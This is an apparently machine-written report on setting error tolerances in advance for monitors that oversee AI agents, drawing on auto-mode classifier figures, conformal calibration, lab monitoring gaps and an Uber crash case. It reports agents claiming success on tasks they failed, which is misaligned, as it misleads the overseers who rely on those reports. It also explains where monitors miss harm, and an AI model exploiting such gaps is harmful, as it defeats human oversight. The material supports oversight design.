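# Committing to Error Tolerances Before Deploying AI Oversight

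## What it means to state error tolerances in advance

An oversight mechanism, or control, is anything that watches, blocks or escalates what an AI system does. It may be a classifier, a second AI model that reads transcripts, a human reviewer or an automatic stop. All of them sometimes stop harmless actions and miss harmful ones. Before switching a control on, the people who run it can decide how much of each kind of error they will accept and put the figure in writing. It is much less clear whether the written figure helps later, when customers, managers or engineers want the control weakened or removed.

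Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its supplier accounts, which includes reading invoices, updating bank details and sending payments. A monitor gives each action a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and holds any action that scores above 70 until a clerk has reviewed it. In one week the agent takes 100,000 actions, ten of which would do real harm, such as paying a forged invoice. The monitor holds eight of those ten, along with about 1,000 harmless actions.

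The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that a control wrongly flags, here about 1%. The *false negative rate*, or miss rate, is the share of harmful cases it misses, here 20%. The score of 70 is the *operating threshold*. If the company raises it to 90, clerks see fewer innocent payments but more forged invoices get paid. Lowering it to 50 has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors at once, the company needs a better monitor.

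Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of the trade-off between false positives and misses. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. A quick first filter on its own blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Anthropic shipped it with a slower second check that re-examines whatever the filter flags, which lowered false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

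The *base rate* is how common harmful cases are among all the cases a control sees. For the payments monitor, it is ten in 100,000, or 0.01%. The *trigger rate* is the share of all cases that the control flags, correctly or not. Here it is just over 1%, close to the false positive rate only because harmful actions are so rare. Their rarity also explains why more than 99% of the monitor's alarms are false even though it wrongly flags only one harmless action in a hundred. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same effect in cars, where most alarms are false, even from a sensitive system with a low false positive rate, because collisions seldom happen. A base rate of 0.01% is plausible. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large computer-security operation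 where about that share of daily alerts had any link to a true attack.

### Why the pressure runs one way

Each of the thousand false alarms harms somebody, such as a supplier who gets paid late or a clerk who loses an afternoon. These people know exactly how the monitor affected them, and some of them are customers. The two forged invoices that the monitor missed produce no complaint until an audit finds them, if one ever does, because a miss is by definition a case that nobody stopped to look at.

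The agent itself is unlikely to fill the gap. In the desktop tasks of *CURA* (2026), a study of runtime alarms for agents that operate a computer, 64 of 71 failed runs ended with the agent claiming it had finished, and none ended with it declaring a failure. Those were botched tasks, not harmful acts, but they suggest that a company may not be able to rely on its agent to admit what it did wrong. Deliberate measurement also produces less evidence about misses than about false positives. Anthropic could measure auto mode's false positives on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, but had only 52 real dangerous actions on which to measure misses, so one more or one fewer miss changes the measured rate by almost two percentage points.

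People also act on their irritation. Without auto mode, Claude Code by default asks the user before it runs a command, so this control triggers very often. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was using these numbers to argue for its own product. The testers were also not guarding their own code, so real users may do better, but the decline over a session is harder to explain by either of these factors.

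Aviation offers an example of what can follow. On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into high ground on its approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board, according to *Boeing 747-300* by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. The radar system at Guam had a function that warned controllers when an aircraft was too low, but staff had limited it to a ring one nautical mile wide, 54 miles out, to get rid of nuisance alerts. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit in the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) crash investigation, traces the change. Staff prepared the new settings in March 1993, and they took effect in February 1995. People at three FAA offices reportedly agreed to use them until somebody found a better answer. No document records the agreement, and a 1996 software update kept the settings.

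The investigators mostly blamed the flight crew. But the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), which reproduces their conclusions, also lists the inhibited warning as a contributing factor. The warning would have sounded about 64 seconds before impact, long enough for controllers to alert the crew. Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA had the function running again with adjusted settings and an average of 18 nuisance alarms a day, so a tolerable compromise seems to have been possible from the start.

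Complaints about false alarms can be legitimate safety concerns. Operators who hear too many false alarms start to ignore the true ones, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes as the "cry-wolf effect". The problem is worse when real threats are rare and the designer also wants few misses. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds something similar for people who review the actions of AI agents. Reviewers tire, and safety peaks when only some actions are escalated to a human. So the clerk who complains about the payments monitor's false alarms may be right. But the company hears the clerk's complaints every day and almost never learns of a forged invoice, so a threshold adjusted in response to complaints will tend to drift upward whether or not it should.

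### What a prior statement could do

An *error tolerance* is a stated maximum for the false positive rate, the miss rate or both. It becomes a *precommitment* when people fix and record it before they face pressure to decide otherwise. For example, the payments company's board might write before launch that the monitor may wrongly hold up to 2% of harmless actions and miss up to 25% of the forgeries that auditors plant each month. The board might also write that nobody may change the threshold while both rates stay within those limits. This could protect the monitor in four ways.

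A tolerance stated in advance could bind the company, if breaking it would have consequences. It could also prepare people for errors. The sales director knew before launch that 2,000 held payments a week were possible, so 1,000 is no scandal. It could shift the burden of proof, since a critic would have to show that the monitor exceeded 2%, instead of its defenders having to justify each held payment. Finally, it could expose attempts to turn the monitor off, because anyone who wants that must change a dated document with names on it. At Guam there was no such commitment to break. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrates this kind of protection with the journalist Walter Lippmann's image of a jewelry store's plate-glass window, which anyone can break, but not without an uproar.

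Informing, shifting the argument and exposing require only a document and some readers. Binding requires more, and it has the deepest theory behind it.

### Binding

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines commitment as tying oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or leaves one worse off. A commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. Schelling's essay explains why someone might gain by giving up freedom in this way. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "$16,000 and no more" achieves little, since the seller knows it is false. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, the statement becomes true, and a seller who knows of the bet can only take the offer or leave it.

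The payments company could do something similar by agreeing with its insurer that the premium rises if anyone loosens the monitor outside the written rule. A manager pressed by a large customer could then truthfully say that the concession is too expensive.

Schelling also explains how such devices fail, and much of this applies to error rates. A pledge of reputation works only if outsiders can see both the promise and the outcome. The seller can pay the third party to release the buyer from his bet. A committed party can also reinterpret what it promised, which is easy with error rates. The company can lower its false positive rate without changing the threshold if it reclassifies some held payments as "suspicious but legitimate" and stops counting them as harmless. Numbers are also hard to hold to. A negotiator who insists on $2.07½ invites the question why not $2.02¼, and Schelling thought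 that only round figures, or figures that follow from a principle, hold well. A board that picked a 25% miss rate because it felt about right is easier to push to 30% than a board that picked it because human clerks miss 25%.

A company that sets its own tolerance is mostly guarding against its own later decisions, whereas Schelling's buyer faces an opponent. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) is therefore the better guide. They asked why a government that made the best possible plan would later abandon it, even with unchanged goals and good information. In their simplest example, the best outcome is that nobody builds on a flood plain. People would stay away if they were sure the government would never pay for dams. But they expect that protecting the houses will be sensible once they are built, so they build, and the government protects them.

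The mathematics is short. Let S measure how well things turn out over two periods, with policies π₁ and π₂ and private decisions x₁ and x₂. People choose x₁ partly by what they expect π₂ to be; X₁ and X₂ stand for the rules by which they choose. A policymaker who waits until period two and then picks the best π₂ leaves out one term that the original plan took into account:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

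The factor in front is the effect of the expected later policy on people's earlier decisions. The bracket is how much those decisions matter, both directly and through what people do next. By period two the houses are built and x₁ can no longer change, so the policymaker sees no reason to count the policy's effect on it. The early plan and the late decision agree only if one of the two factors is zero.

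The payments monitor faces the same problem as the flood plain. If the team that builds the payment workflow expects the threshold to rise as soon as customers complain, it has little reason to clean up supplier records so that the monitor can read them. Six months later the records are still a mess, false alarms are losing the company business, and raising the threshold has become the best option. If the team had believed that the threshold would stay fixed, it would have cleaned up the records.

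This problem differs from the lopsided complaints. A manager who hears only about false alarms has bad evidence, and better evidence might be enough to fix that. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker judges well and looks ahead but still gets a poor result. They write that the reason discretion fails is not that policymakers "are stupid or evil". Only a constraint helps this policymaker, and only where other people adjust their behavior to what they expect. If nobody does, the argument gives no reason to give up flexibility. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* applies the same reasoning to prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks sound.

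They advised making rules simple, so that everyone notices when someone departs from them, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress could legislate economic policy rules that take effect only after two years. The exception for emergencies is an *escape clause*, a condition written in advance under which people may suspend or change a commitment.

### Tolerance, forecast and target

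Most error figures that organizations publish are forecasts or targets rather than tolerances. A forecast is the error rate people expect, a target is the rate they are working toward, and a tolerance is the rate above which they must act. The payments company might forecast 1% false positives, aim for 0.5% and tolerate 2%. At 1.5%, it has missed its forecast and its target, but it doesn't have to do anything about the threshold unless the rate exceeds 2%. If exceeding a figure doesn't require anyone to act, the figure is a forecast or a target, even if the organization calls it a tolerance.

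Auto mode's 17% miss rate is a measurement, not a tolerance set in advance. Anthropic candidly writes that whether it is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against", which leaves open what would happen at 25%. *CURA* comes closer, because it calibrates its alarm to an explicit budget for false alarms. But that budget doesn't limit misses, and only a limit on misses constrains people who want to loosen a control. A company can meet any limit on false alarms by switching the monitor off, and any limit on misses by blocking everything.

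Setting thresholds in advance is a familiar idea in writing on human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as watching an AI system's behavior against benchmarks such as "pre-defined performance thresholds", and says that oversight must also meet economic requirements. An error tolerance is a similar threshold, but it applies to whatever is monitoring the AI system.

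### Objections

People set tolerances in advance, when they know least about how the monitor will perform. Before launch, the payments company has never seen its monitor on real traffic, so its 2% tolerance may turn out to be far too generous or impossible to meet. If it is impossible, the company must either defend a bad number or drop it publicly, which would show everyone that it can abandon its tolerances. Schelling warned of commitments that leave a party stuck in a position nobody can accept. An escape clause or a fixed review date reduces this risk, but also gives people who want the monitor turned off an opportunity to push for that.

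Teams can also treat a tolerance as permission to make errors up to the limit. If the tolerance is 2%, nobody is responsible for reducing an error rate of 1.9%, and a team running at 1% may feel entitled to let its rate rise to 2%. A separate target helps somewhat if someone's job depends on meeting it.

The strongest objection is that a board that sets its own tolerance can also change it. Schelling's stronger examples all take control away from the person bound by the commitment, as with the time lock on a bank vault or the sign on a truck saying that the driver does not control the alarm. The board can still inform people of its tolerance and leave a record when it changes its mind, but it is bound only to the extent that someone outside would penalize it for abandoning the tolerance.

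### The cases

How much of this holds up under real pressure is an empirical question. The nine cases below come from AI, science, banking, software and law. They range from Uber's test car, whose designers held back braking to avoid false alarms, to published safety thresholds that governments now write into law. Each case covers what anyone promised in advance, what pressure came, what happened to the control, and what explains the outcome. Some cases are included because somebody wrote down a number or a rule, and others because they show what can happen when nobody does.

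These cases are not a random sample, because all of them left a public record detailed enough to follow. Such records tend to exist because something went wrong or a company chose to publish. A tolerance that kept a monitor running without incident for ten years would leave almost no public record. The cases can show how a tolerance stated in advance comes to be kept or abandoned, but the number of successes and failures among them is weak evidence of how often either happens.

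## How a tolerance is set, calibrated and tested

Before a board sets an error tolerance, it needs to know which values are sensible, which of those its monitor can meet, and how anyone could check whether it does.

Suppose a company's coding agents carry out 1,000,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. Its monitor makes errors at the rates Anthropic measured for auto mode on real actions, 0.4% false positives and 17% misses. The figure of ten harmful actions is an assumption, since Anthropic gives no base rate. On an average day the monitor raises about 4,000 false alarms, catches 8.3 harmful actions and misses 1.7, so roughly one alarm in 480 is true.

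### From costs to a threshold

Whether that is a good setting depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the monitor knows about it. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Holding the action has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it does damage only if the action was harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × M. Holding is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

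p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs $1 of somebody's attention and a miss costs $10,000, the company should hold any action with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly all the held actions will then be harmless, which is the right outcome at those costs. With the monitor, the company loses $4,000 a day to false alarms and $17,000 a day to misses, compared with $100,000 a day in harm without it.

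The calculation can also start from a setting and find the costs that would justify it. Anthropic's quick first filter, used alone, would raise about 85,000 false alarms a day in this company and miss 0.66 harmful actions. Adding the slower second check removes about 81,000 of those false alarms but misses about one more harmful action. The two-step version is therefore better than the filter alone if a miss costs less than about 78,000 times as much as a false alarm, and better than no monitor if a miss costs more than about 480 times as much. A board that disagrees about whether a forged payment costs $5,000 or $20,000 doesn't need to settle the question, because both figures lead to the same choice.

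F is partly a design choice. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another route, and a human has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic writes that a false positive therefore usually leads to just one retry. The less a false alarm disrupts work, the easier it is to justify a more sensitive monitor, so a product team that makes each block more disruptive also creates a reason to block less often.

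The formula has two practical weaknesses. First, *p* is a probability, and a monitor's score usually isn't. An action that scores 70 out of 100 does not have a 70% chance of being harmful. In the example, the odds that a random action is harmful are 1 to 99,999. An alarm is about 207 times as likely for a harmful action as for a harmless one (83% against 0.4%), so the odds after an alarm are about 1 to 480. If harmful actions rose from ten a day to 100, about one alarm in 49 would be true, even with the same monitor. If a board commits to a particular score, the probability of harm at that score will therefore change with the share of actions that are harmful.

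The second weakness is that one cost is harder to establish than the other. The sales team can calculate the cost of a false alarm from last month's records, but M is a guess about an event that may never have happened, and anyone who wants a looser monitor can attack the guess. Error rates are easier to defend because people can count the errors.

A company could also set the tolerance without weighing the consequences of errors, by requiring the monitor to do at least as well as whatever it replaces. Anthropic used a similar standard when it made auto mode the default, asking whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. This standard follows from a principle, which Schelling thought made a figure easier to hold. But the human testers in Anthropic's study let through 86% of the dangerous commands. A tolerance set at their level would be so loose that auto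 mode, which missed 11% of the same commands, could have missed several times as many without exceeding it.

### When the monitor cannot meet both limits

Suppose the board decides on at most 1% false positives and at most 10% misses. Auto mode's two published settings can't meet both limits, even if the company mixes the settings by using the quick filter alone on a random share of actions and the two-step check on the rest. To bring misses down to 10%, it would have to use the filter alone on about two thirds of actions, which would raise false positives to almost 6%, or 58,500 a day. If it held false positives to 1%, it would miss about 16% of harmful actions. Careful tuning of the second check might do better than a random mixture. But there is a limit to how low any detector can push both error rates together, and if the board sets tolerances beyond it, the company will exceed them from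 the first day.

The commitment therefore has to specify which limit will be relaxed if the monitor can't meet both. If the board relaxes the limit on misses, it accepts less safety in order to keep false positives low. If it relaxes the limit on false positives, it should tell the sales director to expect annoyed users. The board can also keep both limits and restrict the agent until a better monitor exists. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for the most dangerous AI models, requiring a developer to put development on hold if it can't meet the required level of control. If the commitment doesn't settle the question, the board will have to do so when complaints about held actions are already coming in.

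Better information can reduce misses and wrongful blocks at the same time. Anthropic examined auto mode's misses and found that in most of them the classifier had identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tests giving the permission checkers of three coding agents an explicit statement of what the user had authorized, and finds that this reduced both kinds of error.

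Using a stronger model as the checker was less successful. In one product, misses fell sharply, but only because the new model refused to answer and the product blocks any action when its checker gives no verdict. Wrongful blocks rose several-fold. A company that limited misses but not wrongful blocks would have recorded this as an improvement.

### Calibrating to a chosen limit

A company with a limit in hand can tune its monitor without pricing any errors or turning scores into probabilities. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a simple way to do it. Their monitor follows a language model's output as it appears. At each step *t*, a separate model, the verifier, gives a score s_t for how safe the output looks so far, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. High scores mean safe, the opposite of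 the payments monitor's suspicion score, so a higher λ produces more alarms. The false alarm risk is

R(λ) = P(s_t < λ at some step | the output is safe)

To choose λ, the company collects *n* outputs that it knows to be safe and works out, for each candidate threshold, the share R̂(λ) of them that would set off an alarm. It then picks the highest λ for which

[n / (n + 1)] × R̂(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

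where ε is the limit it has promised. With 199 safe samples and a limit of 5%, the left side equals the number of false alarms plus one, divided by 200. The company can therefore accept at most nine false alarms among the 199.

The extra one in the formula stands for the next output, which nobody has seen yet. Suppose the 199 safe samples are ordered by the lowest score each received, worst first, and λ is set to the tenth score. A new safe output is equally likely to land in any of the 200 possible places in that order. It sets off an alarm only if it lands in one of the first ten, which has a 5% chance of happening. This method, conformal risk control, makes no assumption about how good the verifier is, but it needs enough samples to keep 1/(n + 1) from exceeding the limit. A limit of 0.4% would require at least 249 safe samples, even if none of them set off an alarm.

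The promise is also weaker than it sounds. It holds on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, so a board would be wrong to read 5% as a ceiling. With calibration sets of 199 and nine false alarms allowed, the true rate is above 5% for a little less than half of the sets, and for about one in twenty it reaches nearly 8%.

A board that wants a ceiling can use the high-probability variant that Schirmer and colleagues describe. It replaces the observed rate with an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true rate exceeds with only a small probability δ, and picks the highest λ at which this bound is within the limit. With δ at 5%, an exact binomial bound would allow four false alarms among the 199 instead of nine. The stricter guarantee requires a lower threshold, so the monitor raises fewer alarms and misses more harmful outputs.

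Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on harmful conversations and on mathematics problems, where "unsafe" means a wrong answer. The mathematics tests used one model that solves 90% of the problems and another that solves 26%. Both versions kept false alarms within the chosen limits and usually flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. A more complex method, which trains a separate statistical model for every step, raised alarms later. One form of it also exceeded the false-alarm limit at the two strictest settings on the weaker model.

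An audit that looked only at false alarms would have passed all of the following monitors, because each stayed within its false alarm limit, but their catch rates differed widely. In one dataset of harmful conversations, the verifier had been trained for exactly this kind of detection, and the monitor caught nearly everything. In the other, the verifier was a general-purpose safety classifier, and the monitor caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations. A further test on the mathematics replaced the verifier with a free signal, the model's own confidence in its words. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, this lowered the monitor's catch rate from over 90% to about 50%.

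The same rule can limit misses instead. The company calibrates on outputs it knows are harmful and picks the lowest λ that satisfies the inequality. This worked in the mathematics experiments, but it caused many false alarms when the limit on misses was tight. Schirmer and colleagues know of no other monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a miss rate.

A tolerance also needs a unit. Schirmer and colleagues count false alarms per complete output, whereas auto mode's 0.4% is per action. If errors were independent, a session of 200 such actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Real sessions seem to have fewer. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions include a block, right or wrong. But if a board promises "under 1%" without saying whether that means per action, output or session, people can dispute whether it kept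 the promise.

### What it takes to test for misses

Harmful samples are scarce, unlike safe ones, and it takes many of them to establish a low miss rate. Suppose a company's monitor catches every harmful case in a test. If its true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching 59 independent cases in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 cases without a miss support a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. To support a rate below 1%, the company needs 299 cases without a miss. If the monitor misses one case, the company needs 93 cases instead of 59 to support a rate below 5%. The cases also have to be independent, so 299 versions of one forged invoice are closer to one case than to 299.

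Anthropic's 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 8% to 30%. Within that range, the company in the example could be missing fewer than one harmful action a day or as many as three. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first filter and compare designs, which may make the result look slightly better than it should.

Collecting more real cases would help, but the harmful actions are hard to find. At ten a day, 299 would occur in about a month. The 8.3 that the monitor catches each day are among 4,000 alarms, which are tedious but feasible to sort through. The other 1.7 are among 996,000 unflagged actions, and a reviewer checking those at random would read about 590,000 on average before finding one miss.

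Companies therefore write or plant harmful cases, and the measured miss rate then depends on who wrote them. Anthropic has published four figures for auto mode:

| Test cases | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangerous actions from employees' sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study with human testers | 1,053 | 11% |
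| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | not stated | 7% |

The figures come from different versions of the classifier, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, they would have met a tolerance of "at most 10% misses" on two of these sets and exceeded it on the other two. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Outside testers using their own cases got much worse results for permission checkers of this kind. In one experiment in *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, checkers working from their default inputs had an overall miss rate of 58% and wrongly blocked 25% of authorized actions.

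A usable tolerance should specify the test cases used to measure it. Preferably, someone outside the team that tunes the monitor keeps these cases, because a team that can see them will tend to fix those and little else. Apollo kept one set of attacks hidden from Anthropic. On that set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is better evidence of improvement than a score on shared cases.

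A monitor can also appear to break its limit by chance. Suppose the company plants 20 harmful cases a month, its limit on misses is 25% and the monitor's true miss rate is 17%. In about one month in nine, the monitor will miss six or more of the 20 and appear to have broken the limit. With 100 planted cases, it would appear to break the limit less than 2% of the time. If the document doesn't specify how much evidence counts as a breach, people will decide whether a bad result is a real breach or bad luck based on what they wanted beforehand. Banking regulators settled this for risk models with the Basel backtest, which uses a fixed count of exceptions.

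### Why the guarantee lapses

Everything so far assumes that tomorrow's traffic resembles the calibration data. In the picture of the line, the new output has to be equally likely to land in any place. Some changes in traffic don't matter, though. If harmful actions become more common but otherwise look the same, the false positive rate and the miss rate don't change, because the first is a share of harmless actions only and the second is a share of harmful actions only.

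A change in the kind of traffic, by contrast, can raise the false positive rate even if nobody touches the threshold. Suppose the company gives the agents to a new department whose harmless work is unusual enough that the monitor wrongly flags 4% of it. If that department produces a tenth of all actions, the overall false positive rate rises from 0.4% to 0.76%, and false alarms rise from 4,000 to 7,600 a day. People who then complain about a broken promise are right, even though the rate for everyone else hasn't changed.

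People also adapt to the monitor. This tends to help with harmless cases, as users learn to state clearly what they want. But people with bad intentions abandon whatever the monitor catches, so the harmful cases that remain are increasingly the ones it handles badly. The miss rate rises, and a test on 299 cases in January is weak evidence of the miss rate in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that safeguards against misuse can be robust enough at launch but stop being so as new ways around them develop. It therefore advises developers to plan regular reassessments from the start.

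### Who recommends written tolerances

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) makes the most direct recommendation. Under its guideline M2.1, organizations should establish and document "tolerance bands for false positives and false negatives" for the systems that monitor deployed AI, and record how many of each occur. Under guideline M2.2, they should recalibrate the monitoring thresholds on a regular schedule, for example monthly or quarterly, and after major changes such as a model update.

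The two guidelines are in tension. Regular recalibration is the right response to changing traffic, but it also gives everyone who dislikes the monitor twelve chances a year to ask for a looser one. The company can reduce this tension by keeping the tolerance fixed and adjusting only the threshold. In the example, the board would commit to a miss rate of at most 20% on a named set of cases, and the engineers could choose any threshold score that kept the monitor within that limit. M2.2 is compatible with this because it covers thresholds and does not address revising the bands.

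A company can still loosen its monitor through the calibration data while meeting every written limit. Somebody decides each month which cases count as harmful, and the company can drop the awkward ones. Sidhu and colleagues ask organizations to log and validate recalibration decisions, so that there is at least a record of them. They also want to ban suppressing alerts in high-severity categories to reduce noise, which would have prohibited what the FAA's staff did at Guam. They cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. User complaints are thus one of the few ways to learn about misses without planting test cases.

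Under AISI's principles, a developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, then describes them, gathers evidence, plans reassessments and only then decides whether the evidence is sufficient. This order makes it harder to declare the results good enough after seeing them. But the sample requirement, that safeguards "must prevent" users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks, is absolute, and no real safeguard meets it. Without a numerical tolerance, developers with miss rates of 5% and 50% have both failed, and each can argue that it has come close enough.

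AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarizes a later paper that addresses the missing question of what thresholds to set for a given level of risk. Testers estimate how much effort a malicious user would need to get around the safeguards, then use a threat model to convert that effort into an estimate of real-world harm. For misuse, this seems a better starting point than a miss rate, because a determined person can try many times and a low miss rate per attempt may offer little protection. The developer keeps measuring the risk after launch and must improve the safeguards or change the deployment if the risk exceeds the level specified in advance.

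Campos and colleagues give the fullest account of how to set a tolerance. They start with a *risk tolerance*, a limit on harm such as less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. Two kinds of measurement translate this limit into terms engineers can use. A *key risk indicator* tracks how dangerous the system is, for instance its score on a test of hacking skill. A *key control indicator* tracks how well the safeguards work, for instance the number of successful misuse attempts per month. The developer sets thresholds for the two indicators in pairs, so that when the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet the matching one. Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third.

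Suppose the example company will tolerate two harmful actions getting through per day. If its agents attempt ten a day, the monitor may miss at most 20%, so auto mode's 17% miss rate is good enough. If a more capable agent attempts twenty a day, the limit drops to 10%, and meeting it with auto mode's published settings would mean accepting a false positive rate of nearly 6%. A fixed limit on the miss rate therefore allows more harm as agents become more dangerous, even though no figure in the document has changed.

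Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, partly because commercial pressure to meet a release date has not yet built up by then. They would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, as the FAA does for aircraft makers with its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In early 2025 they knew of no AI developer that had explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind they describe. They acknowledge that converting test scores into probabilities of damage remains difficult, and the figures in their worked examples are fictional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has since used their terms to assess what companies publish.

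*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends that companies publish their false positive rates on harmless prompts, their results on shared tests, and an account of how they reassess their safeguards. Companies should report these separately for each major way they offer a model, since the same model may have different safeguards for different customers. Publishing measurements would be a smaller commitment than setting tolerances, but outsiders can't hold a company to a limit unless they can see the measurements.

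### Monitors inside the laboratories

AI companies also run agents internally, with access to company code and computers, and use monitors to watch them. It isn't clear whether any company has published error tolerances for these monitors. More is publicly known about customer-facing safeguards, including the false alarms Anthropic expected when it launched Claude Fable 5.

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers don't even disclose what share of their internal agent activity they monitor. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found in a pilot assessment that Anthropic's internal monitoring left out some of the company's agent traffic. OpenAI missed an incident involving its internal models and the AI platform Hugging Face because it was not running monitors on the evaluations concerned.

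Gaps like these don't appear in a monitor's measured error rates, which cover only the actions it checks. If the monitor in the example checked 80% of the million actions, and the harmful ones were spread evenly, about 3.4 of the ten would get through each day instead of 1.7, though the company could still truthfully report a miss rate of 17%.

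## Uber's test car: braking held back to avoid false alarms

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo XC90. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never braked hard.

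Uber deliberately restricted its test car's emergency braking, partly to avoid false alarms. The investigators describe precise limits on how hard the car could brake, but they don't mention a maximum number of real hazards it was allowed to miss.

### The last six seconds

The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

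| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it expected her to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travel along the next lane |
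| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Move into the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software kept treating her as something that had just appeared. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this. Its operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, their training covered jaywalking, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

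At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or for braking that built up faster than 5 meters per second cubed. The first limit was about three quarters of the braking the car could manage on that road.

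In an emergency, the software began what Uber called *action suppression*. It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert her when this delay began. If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked up to its limits, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

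The alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

The one-second pause for action suppression probably mattered less than it seems to. When it began, only 1.2 seconds remained before impact, and under Uber's limits the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that started braking at once within those limits would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. If Uber had already let braking force build up four times as fast, as it did after the crash, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. Before the pause, the software had already lost 4.4 seconds by failing to work out where she was going.

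### Why Uber held the brakes back

According to the NTSB's preliminary report, as quoted by KQED, Uber disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior." Uber later said it used action suppression because it worried that the software would detect hazards that did not exist and make the car perform extreme maneuvers.

This was a legitimate safety concern, because a car that brakes hard for nothing can be hit from behind. Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't say whether false braking caused any of these. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. But it criticized Uber for also choosing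 not to brake to reduce the severity of a crash, and for not having enough other protection in place.

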